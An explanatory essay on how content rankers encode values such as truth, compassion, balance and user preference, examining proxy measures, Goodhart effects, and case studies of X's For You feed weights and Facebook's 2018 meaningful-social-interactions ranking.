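# Whose values an AI content ranker should serve: truth, compassion, balance or user preference

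## How a ranker turns a value into an ordering

A content ranker is software that decides the order in which a person sees posts, videos or articles. Social networks, video sites, news apps and music services all use one, because they hold far more material than anyone could look through and people mostly read from the top. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Whoever sets the ranker's goal therefore has a good deal of influence over what people read. The goal might be truth, compassion, a balance of viewpoints or whatever each user prefers. A ranker can only sort by numbers, so somebody has to translate the goal into numbers, and much can go wrong in doing so.

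### From billions of items to one list

Large rankers differ in detail but share a design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes in simplified form. In the first step, moderation, people and software remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure narrows perhaps billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. This procedure only has to avoid missing good items, not put them in order.

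Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay summarizes the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. Individual predictions are poor, since people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, but the predictions are accurate in aggregate. Platforms also use classifiers, which label the post itself rather than predict a user's reaction to it. To build one, a company typically pays people to label a sample of posts as, say, toxic or informative, then trains a model to imitate those labels.

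The ranker then combines these numbers into a single score, usually by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is a prediction or a classifier's output, and each w is its weight. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes a formula of this form for its main feed, with negative weights on the probability that the user will block, mute or report. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report from a workshop of platform staff and academics, describe such a sum as the typical core of a ranking formula, to which a company often adds hundreds of other terms.

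Sorting items by score is almost enough, but the top ten might all come from one author. Many systems therefore rerank the leading items, comparing them with one another and changing their order to vary the topics and sources.

### Target, objective and proxy

A ranker's target is the value that the people in charge want it to serve. Its objective is the formula it actually maximises. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in the formula in place of something nobody can measure directly. The most common proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time.

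Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "platforms maximise X" that public argument tends to blur. X may be a headline goal for the whole company. It may be a measure that a team has to improve over six to twelve months, compared with users who did not get the new features. It may be a measure that has to rise in a one- or two-week experiment before a feature launches, or it may be a term in the ranking formula. A company can sincerely pursue quality as its headline goal while its ranking formula gives weight to little except clicks.

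### Four targets of different kinds

Truth is a property of individual claims. A post may make five claims, three of them true, or it may be a photograph of a lake that makes none, though a classifier will still give the photograph a truth score. Compassion describes an attitude, either the one the writer expresses or the one the post evokes in a reader. These can differ, as when a warmly written fundraising appeal irritates people. Balance is a property of a whole list, so ten fair-minded articles about the same party's troubles still make a lopsided front page. Preference is a relation between an item and a person, so a post has as many preference scores as it has readers.

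These differences affect where each target can enter the pipeline. A company can compute a score for truth or expressed compassion once per post and store it. Preference needs a separate prediction for every pair of post and reader. Balance can be measured only once there is a list. Stray and colleagues note that many rankers score each item separately, and that scoring whole lists is more complicated and expensive.

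An invented example shows how much the choice of value matters. A town is arguing about closing its main street to cars, and a ranker must choose which of four posts to put at the top of one resident's feed. Post A is a traffic engineer's summary of vehicle counts. In Post B, a woman describes helping an elderly neighbour who fears losing her bus. Post C is a shopkeeper's case against the closure, and the resident has so far seen only posts in favour. Post D is a video that makes fun of the mayor. Balance is not a property of one post, so the balance column uses a rough substitute, which is how much the post would add to what the resident has already seen. The numbers in the preference column are low because they are probabilities that the resident will engage with each post.

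| Post | Truth | Compassion | Balance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vehicle counts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B: the neighbour | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: the shopkeeper | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| D: the mayor | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ranking by truth alone puts A first, by compassion B, by balance C and by preference D. If all four columns count equally, A wins with 1.90, ahead of C (1.85), B (1.80) and D (1.20). If only the weight on preference rises, A stays first until that weight passes 2, B leads from there up to 7, and D, the joke about the mayor, leads above 7. Doubling only the weight on balance instead puts C first, with 2.75 against A's 2.40.

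Rescaling has the same effect less visibly. An engineer might complain that preference hardly counts in the equal-weight sum because its scores run only from 0.05 to 0.30, and stretch them to run from 0 to 1. The four posts then score 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 1 on preference, and the totals are 2.2 for B, 2.0 for A, 1.9 for D and 1.8 for C. Stretching a range of 0.25 to a range of 1 multiplies every difference by four, so the engineer has in effect given preference a weight of 4, even though the stated weights are still equal. The multiplier also depends on which other posts are in the pool. If a fifth post scores 0.80 on preference and 0 on everything else, it finishes last, but it widens the range enough to move A back ahead of B.

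It is unclear whether such scores can be added. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) revives an old complaint that recommender systems treat the steps between ratings as equal, when ratings only give an order (four stars is better than three, but by an unknown amount). If a truth score only ranks posts, the distances between its values are arbitrary, which makes any sum that includes it arbitrary too.

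### Whether the number measures the value

The example assumed that the scores measured what they were supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named for, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a medical case in which it was badly lacking. Some American health systems use software to pick patients for extra care. The software is meant to put the patients with the greatest needs first, but need is hard to measure, so it predicts cost instead. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Even a perfect prediction of cost would not have helped, because people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily.

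Their tests also apply to a classifier for compassion. Its scores should look plausible, cover the whole concept, including the gruff post that offers a stranger a lift to hospital, and agree with measures already shown to be sound. They should not track politeness or length instead. They should also predict things that go with compassion, such as offers of help in the replies. On this account, validity is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning feeds with what users want, observes that feed tools increasingly use such models to label posts, which makes their validity a pressing question.

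Testing cannot settle some disagreements. Two people may read a post the same way and still differ over whether blunt honesty counts as compassion. Jacobs and Wallach treat such disputes as disputes about values, and they want people to argue them openly rather than hide them in mathematics.

### What happens when a ranker pushes on a proxy

Even a fairly valid proxy can become less valid once it is used. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

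A proxy score can be treated as the true value plus an error. Taking the top ten posts out of a thousand therefore selects both for high value and for large errors in a post's favour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that which effect dominates depends on how often extreme values and extreme errors occur. Where extreme value is more common than extreme error, harder selection keeps increasing true value. As extreme errors become more common, the link between proxy and value weakens until it disappears, and in the worst case further optimisation does harm. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, seems to fit the worse end of that range. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, users rated fewer as good for the world and more as bad for the world than average. This evidence is only suggestive, since users' own sharing also drives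 reach.

People also adapt to how a ranker orders content. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and sensational thumbnails became widespread, so the company shifted towards watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but in the long run more users came back.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this adaptation in isolation. One language model ranked documents in six domains, from retail to news. A program identified the features that distinguished the top tenth, and a second model rewrote roughly 29% of the rest in each round to match. After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the top-ranked documents and its quality, as judged by a third model, had fallen in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. When the rewrites targeted random features instead, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three domains the team tested. The effect is small,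 and quality did not steadily decline (in retail it rose), so the simulation supports only the narrow claim that the ranking signal became a poorer guide to quality.

### What people do and what they say

A ranker that uses engagement to find out what people want relies on revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The case for using behaviour is mostly practical. Behavioural data is plentiful, collecting it takes no effort from users, and ranking by it keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users' time spent fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

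People may not be glad they spent that time. Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people value, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the mismatch "functional" because the system works as designed but still misses what people value. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they made one that was higher in quality than an engagement-maximising feed and that they found more satisfying. The researchers chose people who showed this gap, so the interviews don't measure how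 common it is, though only four people were turned away for not showing it.

Platforms can survey only a few users about a few posts, the wording of the questions sways the answers, and people like to give answers that make them look good. Companies therefore train models to predict how each user would answer. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlate only weakly with real answers, at about 0.2. The ranking formula therefore usually uses a predicted answer, which is another proxy, instead of a preference the user actually stated.

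### The wider catalogue, and who chooses from it

Truth, compassion, balance and preference are only a few of the values a ranker could serve. Stray and colleagues, 22 authors from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, merged four earlier lists of values and took the result to a workshop of about 40 people. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, so the team also drew on African philosophy, the ethics of care and a set of global virtues. They ended with 32 values under six themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety, and societal values. Accuracy and diversity are under public discourse, and compassion is under well-being. The list is not in order of priority, and some of its values conflict, such as free expression and safety.

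The authors suggest an indicator and a design for each value, but the suggestions are uneven. For accuracy, the indicator is the share of misinformation among recommendations, which a platform could at least try to measure. For compassion, the indicator is a questionnaire about how empathetic a person is and the design is suicide-prevention practice, neither of which is close to being a term in a weighted sum.

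Better measurement is therefore one of their eight open problems. Two others are finding feedback that does not come from behaviour and building controls that people want to use, since most existing controls never attract more than a few percent of users. Most rankers optimise for the immediate response and neglect outcomes months away. Nobody can say with much confidence what effects rankers have. For example, depressed people may use social media more whether or not it depresses them. Experiments could settle such questions, but they need platforms and outside researchers to work together, which they find hard. Engineers and policymakers also lack a common vocabulary.

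The remaining problem, which they put first, is that there is no agreed process for deciding which values to prioritise. Their account of how a company builds a value into a ranker begins after somebody has picked the value. Which target a ranker should serve and who decides are therefore separate questions. A company could impose truth on its users, the users could vote for it, or a legislature could require it, and the formula might be the same in each case. Similarly, believing that the resident of the town should decide does not settle whether the joke about the mayor or the vehicle counts should rank first.

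## X's For You feed, which takes behaviour as preference

X opens on its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from other accounts. X orders the feed mainly by predicting what each viewer will do with each post. It aims to serve user preference and treats behaviour as evidence of that preference. The joke about the mayor would rank high if the resident was likely to share it or argue with it.

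### From predicted actions to a score

X put code for the feed online in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called that version "redacted" and said nobody could use it to audit the feed (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*). In August, X released a version ten to fifteen times larger, which included the weights. The company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

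At the centre of the ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which X adapted from xAI's Grok-1. For a given viewer and post, it estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of about sixty actions, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Social Media Today listed the main weights in August:

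| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send privately | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose an angry post and a calm one compete for the top place in one viewer's feed. The probabilities below are invented, and the example counts only likes, replies and reports.

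| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post, probability | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | |
| Angry post, probability × weight | 0.025 | 0.300 | −0.117 | 0.21 |
| Calm post, probability | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | |
| Calm post, probability × weight | 0.100 | 0.050 | −0.012 | 0.14 |

The viewer is four times as likely to like the calm post and a tenth as likely to report it, but the angry post ranks first because the viewer is more likely to reply to it. This order is sensitive to the model's estimate of a very rare event. If the model put the chance of a report on the angry post at 8 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 10,000, the calm post would rank first.

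*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Many people missed this when the weights came out, and wrongly concluded from dividing 234 by 0.5 that one report cancels 468 likes. Mass reporting therefore doesn't directly lower a post's score for other viewers, although the reports might still affect moderation or the model's later training. The weight on reports is huge partly because reports are so rare that their probabilities would otherwise make no difference to the sum.

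X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and it reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%. A last step gives up some score for variety among the leading posts. The transformer never compares candidates with one another, so only these adjustments introduce anything like balance, and the variety step is based on how similar posts are rather than on whether viewpoints are treated fairly.

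X keeps changing the weights. One user, who reads every release with the help of an AI model, recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in early December. These changes don't clearly show growing respect for people who reject posts, because only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts. X also raised the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, though it rose relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

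The "not interested" button comes closest to a stated preference in the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute, writing about the 2023 version, welcomed a high weight on such feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by briefly teaching the system what they don't want. But the formula uses a prediction of whether the user will tap the button, not actual taps.

### What X's corrections suggest about its target

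A reply can be a thank-you or an insult, and a ranker that scores all predicted replies alike treats both as requests for more of the same. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that draw people in by making them angry. In the same post, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that X had responded in July with a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. In X's code, however, the increase is only fourfold. When two people follow each other and one of them writes an original post, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. 404 Media quotes no data for the fall in ragebait.

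If a friend had written the calm post in the worked example, the bonus would raise its score from 0.14 to 0.29, enough to beat a stranger's angry post. A friend's angry post would rise much further, to 1.11. The bonus therefore works against ragebait only if people are mostly friendlier when they reply to friends. In the same month, X also began to favour people a user follows when ranking the replies under a post, according to Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

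In a later correction, X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says it does not count predicted replies to posts labelled as reply bait. One switch is missing from the public code, so *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* could not confirm that the rule was in force.

These changes all discount some behaviour for reasons that don't come from the behaviour itself. Somebody at X has decided that a reply to a friend is good evidence of what a person wants and that a reply to bait is not. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement about people's interests. X's aim is also unclear, because the same weights would result whether it cares about users' satisfaction or has found that fights eventually drive them away.

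In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced that its ranking was moving towards reading time. One new model predicts more accurately how long a viewer will spend on a post, and another helps choose candidate posts by looking for ones that people read to the end. X did not disclose how much influence the new models have. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that Musk also shared a chart of daily "user active seconds" and said they were growing exponentially, though the chart does not establish this.

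Reading time has an advantage over replies, since someone can read a post closely without having anything to say about it. The August code gave each predicted second a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, this means the calm post would catch up with the angry one if the viewer was predicted to spend about 17 seconds longer on it. But people also read arguments and suspenseful nonsense to the end. If the company measures success by total seconds, it is also assuming that people enjoy X more when they spend more time on it.

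### When more time means a better time

The main argument for trusting behaviour is that a company then doesn't have to decide what is good for people. Tastes differ, and users know their own better than an engineer does. Users also give up something when they make a choice, if only a few seconds, whereas they give up almost nothing by answering a survey. Someone who asks for long reports on local government but always watches cooking videos may be describing the person they would like to be.

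*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out when this argument holds. Its example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could take this as a request for more, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. If it had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Even a well-meaning host who looks only at the nearly empty bowl cannot tell these cases apart. The paper gives its imaginary platform no profit motive, to show that the mistake does not depend on greed.

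Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective and wants a certain amount of content. System 1 is impulsive and simply reacts to the item in front of it. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Whatever system 2 wants, system 1 moves on to the next item with probability p, which the authors call the content's "moreishness". While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and afterwards an item is worth nothing. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

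expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, and the second covers the part in which system 1 keeps going regardless. System 2 foresees both parts, and the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Without system 1, p is 0 and the second terms disappear. Longer sessions then mean happier users, and X would be right to maximise session length. To illustrate what happens with system 1, suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

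| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some moreishness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| A lot of moreishness | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and fourth feeds both hold people for ten items, so a company that records only session length would rate them equally. One is the best feed in the table for the user, while the other is no better than staying away. Making that feed any more moreish would turn its expected benefit negative, and engagement would drop at once from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. A company that kept making its feed more moreish would see engagement rise steadily until the user deleted the app.

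In the model, moreish content can be good for the user, because what tempts system 1 is often also more enjoyable for system 2. As moreishness increases, engagement and benefit then rise together at first, but eventually benefit falls while engagement keeps rising. If v in the example rose from 2 towards 3 as p rose from 0 towards 1, the user would be best off at a p of about 0.55, with sessions of about six items. Engagement would peak at more than fourteen items, again with no benefit left. A platform therefore can't tell from session lengths whether to push for more engagement, because that depends on how moreish the content already is. An altruistic outsider who reranked the feed with a browser plugin would have the same problem without other information, such as a few survey answers.

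A defender of behaviour can object that the model simply assumes system 2's preferences are the person's true preferences. Someone who enjoys gossip while disapproving of it might reasonably ask why the disapproval should win. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* offers a partial answer from an experiment. People were more likely to choose items that an algorithm picked to suit what they actually wanted than items picked to suit what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed them more. But they also felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If those intentions carry over into behaviour, a company has its own reasons to serve people's ideal preferences.

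### What users say about the posts

Whether X's feed gives users what they impulsively consume or what they would choose on reflection is an empirical question. The studies below collected their data in 2023 or 2024, so they test X's general method of ranking by predicted engagement, not the weights it uses in 2026.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) examined posts from the feeds of 806 American users of Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranker would have shown each person. The team also retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They then asked participants about all the posts in random order, so that participants would not know which feed a post came from. The comparison controls for whom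 people follow, which earlier work on angry posts and engagement often did not do.

The ranker's selections were angrier than the chronological feed's by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), calculated from the answers for that feed. They were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. Participants felt slightly worse about the other side after reading them. They also felt more of every emotion the team measured, and the increase in happiness is a point in the ranker's favour.

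For each post, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they preferred the ranker's selections to the chronological ones only slightly, by 0.06 SD. Among political posts, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time with the engagement-based feed, so the ranker did increase the behaviour it was built to increase.

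The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each participant had rated highest among the same twenty or so. It was less angry and made people happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be more pleasant partly because it shows views they agree with. This suggests that a liking for one's own political side isn't only a system 1 impulse, and that asking people what they want would not remove it.

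The evidence for this echo-chamber effect is preliminary. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants were crowd workers, who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The engagement-based ranker had also already chosen about half of the available posts, and people might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had held more. When the team broke ties between equally rated posts by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal without a rise in agreeable content.

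### Feeds and users' own values

Asking whether someone wants more posts like this one still measures a reaction to a post. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a standard less tied to individual posts, the importance people attach to 19 basic values such as tradition and caring. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and had a language model label the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. For each person, they then calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between that person's own values and those in the posts.

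The accounts people chose to follow fitted their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the ranker promoted from those accounts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. On average, the ranker promoted posts expressing respect for rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring or concern for everyone. These relationships are weak, but a ranker that had learned people's values should have produced positive ones.

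To find out why, the team looked at what participants did in the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated positively with people's values, at 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans for likes, and higher for reposts. Replies were almost uncorrelated with them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. The team suggests a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and the ranker, which gives replies a high weight, shows them more of those posts. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarizes the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. That overstates the result, since users tended to like and repost content that matched their values.

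The feedback loop is plausible, and Bier described the same problem, but there is little evidence for it. The team could label only 961 actions, by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of those actions. People's own replies also can't fully explain the mismatch, because Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all agreed with their values, yet the main study still found their feeds slightly out of line with those values. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the mechanism. If they are right, the effect should be weaker now, because a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like in the 2023 code they cite, but 10 times as much by August 2026, leaving aside the bonus for friends.

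Their findings do not support ignoring behaviour altogether, because following, liking and reposting seem to be evidence of what people care about. The problem is adding these actions to others that may express the opposite.

### Preferences that the feed helps to form

Both comparisons assume that people deliberately choose which accounts to follow, independently of the ranker. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

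Switching on the For You feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, people were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The feed had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Despite the extra engagement, life satisfaction did not detectably change.

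Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers think this is because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so part of the algorithm's influence stayed in their chronological feeds. This could also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

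The experiment gives good evidence that the feed changed opinions, but only for a limited group. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish for control. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The data on whether participants stayed on their assigned feed was mostly self-reported.

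The change in whom people follow is a problem for the idea that behaviour reveals preferences. Someone who follows an activist because the ranker kept showing that activist's posts has made a real choice, and may be glad of it. X then counts the new follow as evidence of what the person wants and shows them more of the same. Even a ranker that predicted behaviour perfectly could be measuring preferences it had helped to produce. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to the chronological feeds they used as a baseline, because years of algorithmic suggestions had already shaped which accounts people followed.

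## Facebook's attempt to rank for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook set out to change what its feed ranked for, whereas X has corrected its formula piece by piece. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content to helping you have more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook in the short term, but thought the change would be better for them and for the business in the long run.

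Facebook said it made the change to improve users' well-being. A month before the announcement, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had stressed how heavily health and happiness depend on relationships. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, explained that the ranker would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as requests for advice, and move them up. This would leave less space for videos and publishers' posts. Facebook would also continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

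Most of the public record of what followed comes from internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. They point to a second motive, the fear among staff that users would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

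Both motives may have been sincere, but they call for different measurements. A company can count comments to see whether users are going quiet, but to know whether it is helping friendships, it has to find out whether friends feel closer.

### From an aim to points

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to decide how much a like or a comment should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more the people who received them would post. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

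| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values, except that they put some event replies at 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The total was the company's measure of meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and the ranker ordered posts to maximize it.

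Suppose a woman posts that she has found a job. Thirty friends like the post and three write her a full sentence, which earns 30 + 90 = 120 points if friends' interactions count in full. On another post, 20 strangers insult one another in full sentences under a provocative headline. Their comments earn 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points. The discount for strangers lowers the quarrel's score, but a stranger's insult still earns nine times as many points as a friend's like.

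The surveys had given some warning of this. People said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a sentence attached got the top score. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. That omission may matter, because Litt, Zhao and colleagues found in *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?* that meaningful interactions had an emotional, informational or practical impact, which a word count can't detect. They had asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction.

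### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked at first by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

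In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. One post about things "almost all white people are guilty of" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or other commenters. Peretti wasn't neutral, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change. A Facebook researcher then looked at links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. A provocative story may attract both, so the comments didn't necessarily cause the clicks, but a publisher who noticed the pattern would still have had a reason to provoke people.

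Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negativity, and nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the posts. But Facebook's data scientists had their own evidence that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

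Facebook had been studying divisive content since before the change. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a 2016 presentation in which 64% of joins to extremist groups were attributed to Facebook's own recommendation tools. That figure covers group suggestions, not the feed. Facebook also found that hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average, had an outsized influence on how the feed was ranked. Someone who reacts to 1,500 posts sends a ranker a hundred times as many signals as someone who reacts to 15.

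Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the feed's integrity team, proposed reducing the spread of posts that such users disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, objected that this would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%, according to people briefed on the meeting. In September 2018 managers told the feed team that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value".

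Kaplan reportedly called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had been trying to bring rigour to the process, and there was a real danger of engineers building their own politics into the feed. But Facebook had just decided, on its users' behalf, that commenting was better for them than watching videos. It's hard to see why that was less paternalistic than giving the heaviest users less weight.

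### The price of an angry face

The emoji reactions are the clearest example of a single weight going wrong. Late in 2017, an employee asked whether counting an emoji reaction as five likes would favour controversial posts. The employee wrote that a story about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and so reach more people. Colleagues replied that this was possible, according to an NBC News report carried by Canal Meio.

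Anger was the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Even at five points each, anger reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes did. But in 2019 data scientists found that they were much more frequent on toxic posts, low-quality news and misinformation about politics and health.

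People also used the angry face to object to a post. When a user asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg replied that they could use the angry face instead. A researcher later pointed out that Facebook was treating the angry face as a signal to show the user similar posts, and giving it four times the weight of a like.

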